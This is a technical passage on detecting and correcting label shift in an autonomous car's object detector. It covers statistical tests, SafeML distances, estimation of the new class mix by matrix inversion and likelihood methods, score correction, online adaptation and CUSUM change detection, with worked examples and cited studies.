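The two standard experiments date from 2018 and used small, general image sets with independent samples, so they are of only historical interest for present detectors. Lipton and colleagues divided MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each. They removed a varying fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets, trained a small network, and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With no fives removed, the test raised false alarms at the rate they had chosen. With half the fives removed, it had more power than a kernel test, which compares the raw images by similarity, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. Training the network further also increased the test's power, as expected from the calculation for the worse detector.

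Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many more methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated noise, rotations, adversarial images and the removal of 10%, 50% or 100% of one class, and ran each test at a 5% false-alarm level on 10 to 10,000 test images. These are the shares of shifts that three of the methods detected, averaged over all types of shift:

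| Test images | Test on scores | Chi-squared test on labels | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 12% | 11% |
| 200 | 51% | 22% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 67% |

A domain classifier is a second network that learns to distinguish new images from old ones. If it does better than chance on images held back from its training, the data have changed. Training the classifier takes half the window, which leaves a car with 280 tracks only 140 for the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method did badly with 100 images or fewer. It is more useful after an alarm, because it can pick out the images most typical of the new data.

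Most of the simulated shifts in the table altered the images, and many of those barely affect the label counts, which may be why scores seem to do better than labels. When Rabanser and colleagues only removed images of one class, the test on scores detected 7% of cases at 200 images, 33% at 500, 40% at 1,000 and 70% at 10,000. The threshold explains most of these missed cases. With ten classes, they ran ten Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and divided the 5% significance level among them, so at 200 images the gap had to exceed about 0.12. Removing a class that makes up a tenth of the data produces a gap of at most 0.10. At 500 images the threshold is about 0.08, and complete removal, a third of the cases, becomes detectable. Removing half the class takes more than a thousand images to detect, and removing a tenth of it is still too small a change to detect at 10,000. A plain count would have detected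 complete removal with far fewer images, since 200 images should contain about 20 of the class and finding none is overwhelming evidence of a change.

Both approaches are still in use. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) includes black box shift detection and the domain classifier among its baselines. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the *Failing Loudly* detection rates for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and kernel tests to within three to five percentage points on average. They then tried similar tests on a 137.5-million-row table from an online shop, where the column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on every block of data, whether or not it had changed. They attribute this to columns that resembled ID numbers, which differed whenever the reference and current data were sampled differently. A car's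 monitor would fail the same way if its inputs included a timestamp or an odometer reading.

The clearest recent evidence for counting labels comes from language models. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story, and made some topics ten or a hundred times as common as others. A chi-squared test on the predicted labels, in windows of 50 items, detected 95% of these shifts with one model and 99% with another, after about 36 items. Detectors based on confidence or on the network's internal representation of the text detected 0% to 1%, because each item looked normal on its own. Windows of 50 were enough because the changes were far larger than 15% to 25%. The test raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams against a target of 5%, but with 50 streams per model, that is three and five alarms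 where two or three were expected.

Window size matters for other tests too. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several tests on satellite images. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift reliably even at the smallest window. It adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, whereas Kolmogorov-Smirnov uses only the largest gap. A detector based on the Hellinger distance needed much larger windows. The shift was from one image collection to another, so the results apply to changed appearance at least as much as to a changed mix.

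### SafeML and its distance measures

SafeML is the main alternative from safety engineering. It stores the cumulative distribution of each feature for each class in the training data, collects a buffer of new inputs on the road, and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. The distance measures include Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises and Wasserstein (the area between two cumulative distributions). If the distance is small, the car can trust the classifier. If it is somewhat larger, the car should collect more data, and if it is large, the car should involve a person or respond safely in some other way. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025).

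Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, tested the approach on driving data. They cropped the labelled objects from nuImages, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes, and computed five distances between the training and test images of each class. Average accuracy was 91%. Barriers had the lowest accuracy, at 76%, and their distances also stood out, which Bergler and colleagues attribute to the variety of objects in that class. They conclude that distance and accuracy are correlated. But their test set was a random half of the nuImages validation data, so neither the class mix nor the driving conditions had changed. They set no threshold, and their software was too slow to run in real time.

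SafeML is also a poor test for label shift for a more basic reason, which is that it computes its distances within each class, where label shift changes nothing. On the road it has to group objects by predicted class, so label shift does change the groups slightly. In the running example, the share of real pedestrians among tracks labelled "pedestrian" rises from 89% to 94%, which is much harder to detect than the rise in the label's share from 15.2% to 24.0%. SafeML is suited to detecting changes in appearance, including the dusk example that a count misses, and could run alongside a count.

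Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, worked on how to choose the window size and threshold, which SafeML had left unspecified. They classified driving styles as safe, moderate or dangerous in the driving simulator CARLA. A power calculation gave a window of 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. Because these frames are successive, they carry far less information than 120 independent samples would. To set the threshold, they started from the distance between misclassified samples and the training data, then raised it step by step, comparing true alarms with false ones. This rightly ties the alarm to errors and not merely to change. The test was easy because a batch counted as a failure only if every sample in it was wrong, yet the results were still much worse for the dangerous driving style. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes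 threshold tuning as a challenge.

### A real change can be harmless

A test of exact equality will raise an alarm on every street if it gets enough tracks, because no street has exactly the reference mix. Suppose a fleet collects 100,000 effective tracks in a district where pedestrians make up 15.5% of road users. The share of pedestrian labels is 15.64%, almost four standard deviations above the reference 15.2%, so the test rejects equality even though the average error has only risen from 3.20% to 3.24%.

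Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected harmless changes in real data. They flagged MNIST's official split into training and test sets, which researchers had assumed was random, because of a slight, harmless difference in how people had drawn the sixes. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects photographed from the other. The tests detected the change, but accuracy held up. Saeed and colleagues likewise found no loss of accuracy under the changed topic mix that their chi-squared test detected well.

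The remedy is to replace exact equality with a band of mixes that the engineers have decided to accept, and to raise an alarm only on evidence that the mix lies outside it. The band should come from errors. If the engineers accept up to 20 pedestrians labelled as cars per 1,000 tracks, the limit in the running example is 20% pedestrians. The average error there is 3.6% and the share of pedestrian labels is 19.6%. The null hypothesis becomes "the label share is at most 19.6%", and the test is one-sided, so a street with few pedestrians no longer raises this alarm. (A sudden shortage of pedestrian labels may still deserve a separate check, since the detector may have stopped recognising people.)

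A band makes the test slower, because 24.0% is closer to 19.6% than to 15.2%. Holding false alarms to 1% at the edge of the band, with 90% power at 25% pedestrians, takes about 1,120 independent tracks instead of 280. With only 280, the alarm threshold rises from 59 pedestrian labels to 71 and the power falls to about a third. Most designs can allow more than 1% at the edge, because the mix will seldom be exactly there. If the engineers allow 10%, the threshold for 280 tracks is 64 labels, the power is about 70%, and fewer than one window in a thousand gives a false alarm at the reference mix.

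With many classes, it's simplest to test the error directly. Each label gets a weight, chosen so that under label shift the average weight over many tracks equals the average error. In the running example the weights are 10.9% for a pedestrian label and 1.8% for a car label. At the new mix this gives

0.24 × 10.9% + 0.76 × 1.8% ≈ 4.0%,

which is the true error rate. The weights come from inverting the confusion matrix, the same step that recovers the true mix. The monitor then tests one average against one limit, however many classes there are, and the engineers can give mistakes about pedestrians a higher cost than mistakes about parked cars.

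An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the mix is outside the band until the tracks show that it is inside. This is more cautious, because with too little data the car drives carefully instead of raising no alarm. But even on a street with exactly the reference mix, the test needs about 990 independent tracks to have a 90% chance of showing that pedestrians are below 20%. With a design effect of 2.8 and 100 tracks a minute, every trip would start with 28 minutes of cautious driving. An equivalence test therefore makes more sense when a company is using its fleet's logs to decide whether to open a new district, because it can wait for the data.

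## Estimating the new mix and correcting the detector for it

An alarm from the test shows that the class mix has changed, but not what it has changed to. Software can estimate the new mix from the same label counts, then use that estimate to calculate the new error rate and correct the detector's scores. Corrected scores alone are not enough to conclude that the car can carry on at normal speed.

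### Working back from labels to road users

In the running example the share of pedestrian labels is 0.02 + 0.88π, where π is the true share of pedestrians. If 24.0% of the labels in a window are "pedestrian", then

π = (0.240 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.25.

Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation. With more classes, software multiplies the observed label shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator for screening tests in the 1960s.

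The division magnifies chance variation. With 280 independent tracks, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 19% to 31%. The worse detector from the previous section mislabels 40% of pedestrians and 10% of cars, so its divisor is 0.50. Its interval runs from 15% to 35%, which still includes the old mix.

Errors in the confusion matrix also affect the estimate. If the validation data understate the rate at which the detector labels cars as pedestrians by one percentage point, the estimated share of pedestrians comes out about 0.85 points too high. The same error in the rate at which it labels pedestrians correctly shifts the estimate by only 0.28 points, because there are three times as many cars as pedestrians. The relative error is largest for rare classes. If cyclists are 1% of tracks, an error of 0.2 points in how often other objects are labeled as cyclists changes the estimated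 share of cyclists by more than a fifth.

### Why confused and rare classes make the estimate unstable

Lipton and colleagues bound the error in the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the factors by which each class has become more or less common. With high probability,

squared error ≤ (constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here n is the number of labelled validation examples, m the number of unlabelled examples from the road, k the number of classes and ‖w‖ the length of the vector of weights. The bound depends on the confusion matrix through the matrix's smallest singular value σ, and halving σ quadruples the bound. Each entry of this matrix is a share of all validation tracks, not of the tracks in one class. More road data shrink only the second term, so a fleet can't make up for a small validation set by driving further.

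Rare classes and confusion between classes both make σ small. Even for a perfect detector, σ equals the share of the rarest class. In the running example, σ would be 0.15 for a perfect detector and is 0.135 for the actual one. If the rarest class had a share of 1%, a perfect detector's σ would be 0.01. For confusion, suppose that cyclists and motorcyclists are each 5% of tracks, and that the detector outputs "cyclist" for 70% of cyclists and 60% of motorcyclists. A sample of 2,800 independent tracks contains about 280 of these riders. The estimate divides by 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so the cyclists' share of the riders comes out as 50%, plus or minus 56 points. Merging the two classes gives a usable estimate of their combined share, but no longer distinguishes cyclists from motorcyclists. The combined share is 10% of tracks, plus or minus 1.1 points, provided that the detector doesn't confuse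 either class with anything else.

Inverting the matrix can give a negative share. On a motorway with 1% pedestrians, about 2.9% of labels are "pedestrian", most of them wrong. In nearly a fifth of windows of 280 tracks, the share of "pedestrian" labels falls below 2% by chance, which makes the estimated share of pedestrians negative. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before retraining a classifier. If σ is below a chosen limit, their algorithm sets every weight to 1 and so makes no correction. They warn that correcting when nothing has shifted may damage the classifier, and propose correcting only after a test has found a likely shift.

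### The likelihood method and its successors

Matrix inversion uses only the labels. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method in 2002 that uses the scores themselves, and Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe its two alternating steps. Starting from the reference mix, the software

1. adjusts every track's scores to the current estimate of the mix, by multiplying each class's score by (current share / reference share) and rescaling the results to add up to one;
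2. averages the adjusted scores over all tracks and takes the result as the new estimate.

The likelihood method repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. Suppose that the detector gives only two pedestrian scores, 0.89 for tracks that it labels "pedestrian" and 0.018 for the rest, and that these are the true probabilities at the reference mix. If the detector labels 24% of tracks "pedestrian", the estimate goes from 15% to 22.7%, then 24.5%, then 24.9%, and settles at 25%. The matrix gave the same answer, because two scores hold no more information than two labels. Real scores are more finely graded, so the likelihood method can be more precise than the matrix.

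The scores have to be real probabilities for this to work, and neural networks are often overconfident. Calibration corrects this by rescaling the outputs until, for example, about 80% of the objects with a pedestrian score of 0.8 are pedestrians. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere compared estimators on CIFAR-10 with and without calibration. In the extreme shift, one or two of the ten classes typically dominated and several almost vanished, while in the mild one most classes stayed between 6% and 13%. These are the mean squared errors of the estimated weights, in thousandths, with 2,500 validation images:

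| Estimator | Extreme shift, raw scores | Extreme shift, calibrated | Mild shift, raw scores | Mild shift, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of labels | 50.1 | – | 1.30 | – |
| Matrix inversion with a penalty on large changes | 5.27 | 4.07 | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Likelihood method | 14.06 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.03 |
| Incremental update | 12.62 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.35 |

After a mild shift the plain count did better than either established method on raw scores, since both added more noise than they removed bias. Calibration then reversed the order between the likelihood method and the matrix in the extreme case. (The column uses vector scaling, which fits a factor and an offset for each class.)

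The incremental update is Zhang, Batista and Kanhere's own method. It accepts the labels the classifier is most confident about and takes their mix as a first estimate. It then goes through the remaining images in order of confidence, adjusting each one's scores and adding its new label to the count. Because it counts labels instead of averaging scores, it depends less on exact calibration, but it can't improve on the original count unless some labels change. In the two-score example none do, so it would return 24% and stay there. It works best with an accurate classifier that has few doubtful cases.

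The method in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the new mix and the confusion matrix as uncertain and returns a range for each share. A monitor can use that range directly, for instance by acting on its upper end for pedestrians. The method also assumes that similar classes have similar shares and similar confusions, which steadies the estimates for rare classes. It had the smallest error in every experiment, with a summed absolute error of 0.22 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, against 0.71 for the next best method. The comparison warrants some caution because it also lists an error of 2.10 for the likelihood method, which is above the maximum possible error of 2 between two sets of shares that each add up to one.

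Road data have a few very common classes and many rare ones. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, tested the effect of such imbalance in the training data. When the most common of 100 classes had five times as many training images as the rarest, the matrix inversion estimate had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.046 from the true mix. When the ratio was fifty to one, under the same kind of test mix, the divergence was 3.136, and the classifier corrected with that estimate was 40.6% accurate. At that ratio, an earlier Bayesian method, which pulls the estimate towards an even mix, had a divergence of 0.109 and 50.4% accuracy. Hu and Barria's refinement of that method had the lowest divergence throughout. Their streaming version, which handles one image at a time, needed 1,500 to 2,000 images to settle. At 100 independent tracks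 a minute, that would take 15 to 20 minutes, though a detector with ten classes should need less time.

### Missed objects and false detections

All of these estimators come from classification, where every object gets exactly one label. A detector also fails to count objects it misses and counts objects that don't exist, so the equations have to use numbers of objects instead of shares.

Let A be the actual number of pedestrians or cars within range over some period, d the fraction of each class that the detector finds at all, and b the number of false tracks with each label. The expected counts N are

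N(pedestrian) = 0.90 d(ped) A(ped) + 0.02 d(car) A(car) + b(ped)

N(car) = 0.10 d(ped) A(ped) + 0.98 d(car) A(car) + b(car).

Software recovers the true numbers by subtracting the false tracks and solving the two equations. The columns of the matrix of coefficients in these equations add up to the detection rates instead of 1.

Suppose that the detector finds 98% of cars and 80% of pedestrians, and that over ten minutes it produces 10 false pedestrian tracks and 5 false car tracks (illustrative figures again). If 750 cars and 250 pedestrians come within range, the expected counts are

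N(pedestrian) = 180 + 14.7 + 10 = 204.7

N(car) = 20 + 720.3 + 5 = 745.3.

Pedestrian labels are 21.5% of the total, from which the classification formula gives a pedestrian share of 22.2%. At the reference mix it gives 13.5%, so the estimated rise is 8.7 points instead of 10. Subtracting the false tracks and solving the full equations recovers the true counts of 250 and 750.

False detections can make the class mix appear to change when traffic has only thinned out. They come from signs, shadows and reflections, so their number depends more on the distance driven than on the number of road users. Suppose the class mix stays at 15% pedestrians, but only 100 objects come within range in the ten minutes instead of 1,000. The 10 false pedestrian tracks now make up almost half of all pedestrian labels. The share of pedestrian labels rises from 13.9% to 20.4%, and the classification formula gives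 an estimate of 21% pedestrians. Any test on label shares has the same weakness at night. Subtracting the expected number of false tracks for the distance driven corrects the error.

Engineers need to measure d and b per track, because the per-frame rates are different. The detector may miss a person in a third of the frames during five seconds in view and still produce a track. People also have to search the recordings for objects that have no box, and engineers should measure the rates within the same range limit and road contexts as the reference mix.

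### Correcting the scores

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an object with image x belongs to class y is proportional to the share of that class times the probability of such an image within the class. Label shift changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. So

q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x) / Σ [q(y′)/p(y′)] p(y′|x),

where the sum over all classes y′ makes the results add up to one. When pedestrians go from 15% to 25% of tracks, their weight is 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.67 and the weight for cars is 0.75/0.85 ≈ 0.88. A pedestrian score of 0.30 becomes

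0.30 × 1.67 / (0.30 × 1.67 + 0.70 × 0.88) ≈ 0.45.

The label is still "car", but any track with an original pedestrian score above about 0.35 is now labeled "pedestrian". The p(y) in the formula has to be the mix built into the scores, which is normally the training mix. If the engineers trained on extra images of pedestrians, that mix will differ from the reference mix on the road.

Uncertainty about the mix makes the corrected scores uncertain too. If the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 31%, a score of 0.30 could correct to anywhere from 0.36 to 0.52, so 280 tracks are too few to determine even the label.

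Correction moves the threshold between the classes but doesn't separate them any better. Suppose the log-odds of the scores follow bell curves of equal width for cars and pedestrians, and that the detector mislabels 2% of cars and 10% of pedestrians before correction. Per 1,000 tracks at the new mix, correction lowers the number of pedestrians labelled as cars from 25 to 18 and raises the number of cars labelled as pedestrians from 15 to 23, so the total stays at about 40. A safety engineer may well want this trade, even though it doesn't improve accuracy. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere likewise saw no significant change in accuracy after correction except under their most extreme shift, where it rose slightly.

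Correcting an object detector is more complicated because the network also decides whether a candidate box contains anything at all, and it discards boxes with low scores. The correction for that decision depends on the change in the number of pedestrians per minute, not the change in their share of tracks. On the quiet evening described earlier, pedestrians reach 25% of tracks only because there are fewer cars. Applying the weight of 1.67 to a box that is either a pedestrian (0.30) or nothing (0.70) would raise the pedestrian score to 0.42, although there are no more pedestrians than before. If the number of pedestrians really has risen by two thirds, the higher score is right, and software should apply the weight before the detector discards low-scoring boxes, because it can't recover them afterwards.

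### Whether to correct only upwards

The same formula lowers pedestrian scores wherever few pedestrians are expected. On a motorway with 1% pedestrians, a score of 0.80 drops to 0.19, and a track needs an original score of about 0.95 to keep the pedestrian label. Under the bell curves above, this cuts the average error from 2.1% to 0.5%, because far fewer cars are labelled as pedestrians. But it also raises the share of pedestrians labelled as cars from 10% to 34%.

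Zhang, Batista and Kanhere found the same pattern in the extreme shifts they tested. After correction, accuracy rose slightly but average recall fell considerably. Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier labels correctly. Averaging it over classes gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Zhang and colleagues consider average recall a fairer measure than accuracy when some classes are rare.

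One response is to let a correction raise pedestrian scores but never lower them. The best argument for this is that the estimate always lags behind the real mix. In the earlier example of a motorway crash, where the share of pedestrians jumps to 8%, the score of 0.80 should become 0.66. Until the window catches up, software that corrects in both directions still lowers it to 0.19, so it suppresses detections of the pedestrians who have just appeared. An upward correction that lags or overshoots mostly delays the car.

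It can make the vehicle less safe as well as slower, though. With the uncorrected scores, more than two thirds of the objects labelled as pedestrians on that motorway are cars, and a vehicle that brakes hard for each of them risks being hit from behind. Raising the score of one class also lowers the others. Suppose a cyclist is scored 0.40 for cyclist, 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.25 for car. The upward correction for pedestrians raises the pedestrian score to 0.48, so the detector labels the cyclist a pedestrian and the planner expects them to move at walking pace.

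Correcting the probability of a person only upwards is a reasonable safeguard for the choice between a car and a person, because many planners receive only the top label and the estimated mix is always out of date after a sudden change. If the planner receives probabilities and the mix is up to date, it can instead use the fully corrected probability and weigh the harm of each error, as statisticians would prefer. For example, if hitting a person is 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, the planner should brake at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%, so it would brake at a corrected score of 0.19. The upward-only rule should cover pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users as one group, so that none of them loses its label to another. The software should also keep the unaltered probabilities for estimating error rates, because the raised ones would overstate the number of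 pedestrians.

### Correcting continuously

A car crossing a city meets a new mix of road users every few minutes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, update the weights after every unlabelled observation. By the matrix formula, a single "pedestrian" label from the detector gives an estimate of 111% pedestrians, and a single "car" label gives −2%. Neither percentage is possible, but if 24% of the detector's labels are "pedestrian", the estimates average 25%. The same averaging also estimates the current error rate, as the label weights in the previous section do.

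Wu and colleagues give two algorithms that use these estimates. One adjusts its weights slightly after each observation to lower the estimated error. The other sets the mix to the average of all estimates so far, so it responds slowly to changes. After half an hour at 15% pedestrians and two minutes at 25%, that average is 15.6%. They prove that each algorithm's average error exceeds that of the best fixed set of weights, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on the changing subjects of research papers, both algorithms matched or beat the best fixed weights.

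In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that matching the best fixed set of weights is a weak guarantee, because no fixed set does well when the mix keeps changing. They also point out that Wu and colleagues' proof assumes a convex error function, roughly one with a single valley, and that the function Wu and colleagues use can hardly be convex. Bai and colleagues instead compare their method with the best model for the true mix at each moment. They run several copies of the model that learn at different speeds, and a second algorithm relies more on the copies that are doing best, so fast learners take over after a sudden change and slow ones while the mix is steady. The average excess error is at most on the order of (V/T)^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds and V is the total change in the mix. Having eight times as many rounds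 with the same total change halves this bound.

The method needs an invertible confusion matrix and the labelled training data, or a compressed version of the data. It also retrains the model as the car drives, so after an hour the model is no longer the one engineers validated. Adjusting only the class weights leaves the network unchanged and is easier to limit and undo. In either case, the guarantee covers only average performance over a long run, so the detector can meet it despite performing badly for the first minute outside a stadium, as long as it performs well in the following hours.

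### Retraining for one mix or for many

If a new mix lasts, a company can adapt the detector itself. Chapman and colleagues predict the class mix of unlabelled images and use the prediction to choose training labels. One copy of the detector, the teacher, labels the new images, and its most confident detections become training labels for a second copy, the student. The confidence cut-off differs by class so that the labels follow the predicted mix, rather than including too many examples of common classes and too few of rare ones.

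The results are given in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and classifies objects. When a detector was adapted from Cityscapes to the night images of BDD100K, the method scored 24.2 and the strongest earlier one 19.5. This 4.7-point gain is not an effect of the mix alone, because night also changes how everything looks. The daytime images separate the two effects better. On those images, the detector scored 35.4 when the training labels followed the old mix, 39.2 with the predicted mix and 40.2 with the true one, so using the predicted mix raised the score by 3.8 points. On images with artificial fog, where the mix was the same as before, the method tied with the earlier one.

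The adaptation took 42,000 rounds of training on images from the new setting, so it is a task for a data centre after the drive. The adapted detector still scored 24.2 at night, far below the 32.7 of a detector trained on labelled night images.

Robust training happens before the car meets any new mix. The method of Zhang, Menon and colleagues, the 2020 work on coping with label shift, minimises the error under the worst mix within a set distance of the training mix. In its most extreme form, which allows any mix at all, the error rates of the two classes have to be equal, because the worst mix would otherwise consist entirely of the weaker class. Under the bell curves of the running example, both rates are then about 4.8%:

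| Average error (illustrative) | Original detector | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 15% pedestrians | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 25% pedestrians | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 45% pedestrians | 5.6% | 4.8% |

The robust detector has a lower average error only when pedestrians make up more than 35% of the mix. But it mistakes pedestrians for cars half as often in every mix, and it does so from the first second, without needing a window, an estimate or an alarm. However, it mistakes cars for pedestrians more than twice as often.

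### Confirming a correction with labelled data

None of these methods checks its own result, so new data must be labeled before the vehicle can rely on a correction instead of driving cautiously. Annotators can check the estimated mix by labeling a random sample of tracks from the new district. With 400 independent tracks, an estimated share of 25% is accurate to within about four percentage points.

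Checking the corrected labels on a random sample is wasteful, because the old and corrected labels agree on almost every track. Under the bell curves, they differ on about 16 tracks in 1,000, where "car" has become "pedestrian". It is enough to collect 10,000 tracks and check the true class of the 160 or so whose label changed. About 47% of those should turn out to be pedestrians. If labelling a pedestrian as a car is ten times as bad as the reverse, the correction is worthwhile when more than 1/11 (9%) of the changed tracks are pedestrians, and checking 160 tracks is plenty to establish this.

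Missed pedestrians have no tracks to sample, so annotators have to go through whole recordings from the new district and count the people without a box. In the detection example, the detector misses 50 of the 250 pedestrians, compared with 30 of 150 at the reference mix, which is 20% in both cases. If annotators find that it misses 30% in the new district instead, the correction uses the wrong matrix. Reweighting can recover only the missed pedestrians whose boxes the detector found and then discarded.

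Suppose the engineers accept up to 20 pedestrians labelled as cars per 1,000 tracks, the limit used for the test. Correction lowers the figure from 25 to 18, but this alone doesn't show that a fallback is unnecessary. If the window puts the share of pedestrians at 19% instead of 25%, the correction is too weak and the figure is 21. The limit also doesn't cover the 50 people the detector never reported. A company can settle these questions for a district with some days of labelling, then let its cars use the correction there. The first car to meet the new mix has no such confirmation, and it also lacks a good estimate for the eight minutes or so it takes to fill its window.

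## Watching continuously without piling up false alarms

A car that runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every minute for eight hours runs 480 tests. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, they produce 480 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 99.2%. A thousand such cars would produce about 4,800 false alarms a day. A monitor that runs all day therefore needs a guarantee that covers the whole drive rather than a single window.

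### Why one test cannot be repeated all day

The running example has 100 tracks a minute, equivalent to about 36 independent tracks at a design effect of 2.8. To be cautious, the calculations below assume 30 independent tracks a minute. At that rate, the 280-track window takes over nine minutes to fill, so tests a minute apart share most of their tracks. The car still gets 4.8 false alarms on average, but they come in bursts.

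Letting the window grow and checking until the p-value falls below 1% is worse. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the number of pedestrian labels will eventually be any given number of standard deviations from its expected value, so a monitor that checks after every track is certain to raise a false alarm. Checking a 5% test at just ten evenly spaced points raises its false-alarm rate to about 19%. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) point out in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* that traditional tests need a sample size fixed before any data are collected.

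An engineer could divide the 1% false-alarm allowance equally among the 480 tests, giving each a rate of 0.002%. But the window would then need about 560 tracks instead of 280, and the allowance would still run out after eight hours.

### A running sum that restarts at zero

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and has no fixed window. It gives each track a score, the logarithm of how much likelier the track's label is under the new mix than under the reference mix. For a change from 15% to 25% pedestrians, the scores are

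pedestrian label: ln(0.240 / 0.152) = 0.457

any other label: ln(0.760 / 0.848) = −0.110.

The detector adds up the scores and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. A pedestrian label raises the sum about four times as much as any other label lowers it. If the first six labels are car, pedestrian, car, car, pedestrian, pedestrian, the sum goes 0, 0.457, 0.347, 0.237, 0.694, 1.151.

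At the reference mix the scores average −0.0235, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 25% pedestrians they average

0.240 × 0.457 − 0.760 × 0.110 ≈ 0.0264

The sum climbs by an average of 0.0264 per track (from the unrounded scores). With an alarm threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21, the alarm comes after roughly 9.21 / 0.0264 ≈ 350 tracks, or 12 minutes. Without the restart, the sum would have fallen to about −42 after an hour of ordinary traffic and would first have to climb back.

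The same detector also responds to changes of other sizes:

| New share of pedestrians (illustrative) | Average delay in tracks | Time at 30 tracks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | 50 minutes |
| 25% | 350 | 12 minutes |
| 35% | 120 | 4 minutes |
| 60% | 46 | 1.5 minutes |

The average score is zero at 19.7% pedestrians. Just above that share, the sum reaches the threshold only after a chance run of pedestrians, which is why a 20% share takes so long to detect.

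### What the threshold guarantees

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that a threshold of ln(10,000) gives an average run length of at least 10,000 tracks. The proof works like a bet. Suppose a gambler puts down one new euro at every track, betting that the mix has just changed. A pedestrian label multiplies every stake on the table by 0.240/0.152 = 1.579, and any other label multiplies it by 0.760/0.848 = 0.896. At the reference mix the average factor is

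0.152 × 1.579 + 0.848 × 0.896 = 1,

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, and after n tracks the table holds n euros on average. The CUSUM is the logarithm of the most successful stake. At an alarm that stake is worth at least 10,000 euros, and this can't happen before 10,000 tracks on average, because the gambler would otherwise be making money from a fair game.

At 30 tracks a minute, 10,000 tracks take only five and a half hours, so the guarantee alone is modest. This detector's actual average run length is much longer, around half a million tracks, because the proof counts all the stakes while the CUSUM uses only the best one. Shin and colleagues warn that the threshold can be very conservative for this reason. An engineer who trusts the reference mix can simulate the detector and lower the threshold to about 5.2, which gives a true average run length near 10,000 tracks and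 a delay of about 200.

A long average run length doesn't rule out an early false alarm. Run lengths vary widely, so even with an average of 10,000 tracks, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000.

When both mixes are known, no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, a classical result that Shin and colleagues cite. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Ten times as many false alarms would shorten it by ln(10) / 0.0264 ≈ 87 tracks, or three minutes.

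In 12 minutes at 30 km/h, the car drives six kilometres, meets about 1,200 tracks (the raw count, not the independent equivalent) and labels about 30 pedestrians as cars, compared with 18 at the reference mix. A CUSUM on the class mix is therefore useful for lasting changes, such as a new district, a street festival or the start of the tourist season. It can't protect the next pedestrian, whose safety depends on the detector and on how cautiously the planner treats doubtful objects.

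### Using the detector's scores

Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, apply CUSUM to a classifier's probabilities instead of its labels. If s is the pedestrian score of a track, π₀ the old share of pedestrians and π₁ the new one, label shift makes the track likelier under the new mix by the factor

[π₁/π₀ − (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)] s + (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀).

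In the running example this is 0.784s + 0.882. A pedestrian score of 0.99 adds 0.51 to the sum, an uncertain score of 0.51 adds 0.25, and a score of 0.02 subtracts 0.11. If every class were known for certain, the delay would be about 270 tracks, so accurate scores give a delay between 270 and 350.

The gain depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Evans and G'Sell simulated data with 150 features and compared a linear classifier with a more flexible quadratic one that suited the data better. The quadratic classifier detected the change sooner when there was plenty of training data, but the linear one was faster when there was little, because its probabilities were then more accurate. An engineer should therefore calibrate a neural network's scores first.

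Treating hard labels as scores of 0 and 1 in the same formula is a mistake. The formula uses the true pedestrian shares, 15% and 25%, but at the reference mix 15.2% of tracks are labeled "pedestrian". This raises the average factor from 1 to 1.0016, so over 1,000 tracks the stake grows almost fivefold on average even when the mix hasn't changed. A CUSUM on labels has to use the label shares, 15.2% and 24.0%.

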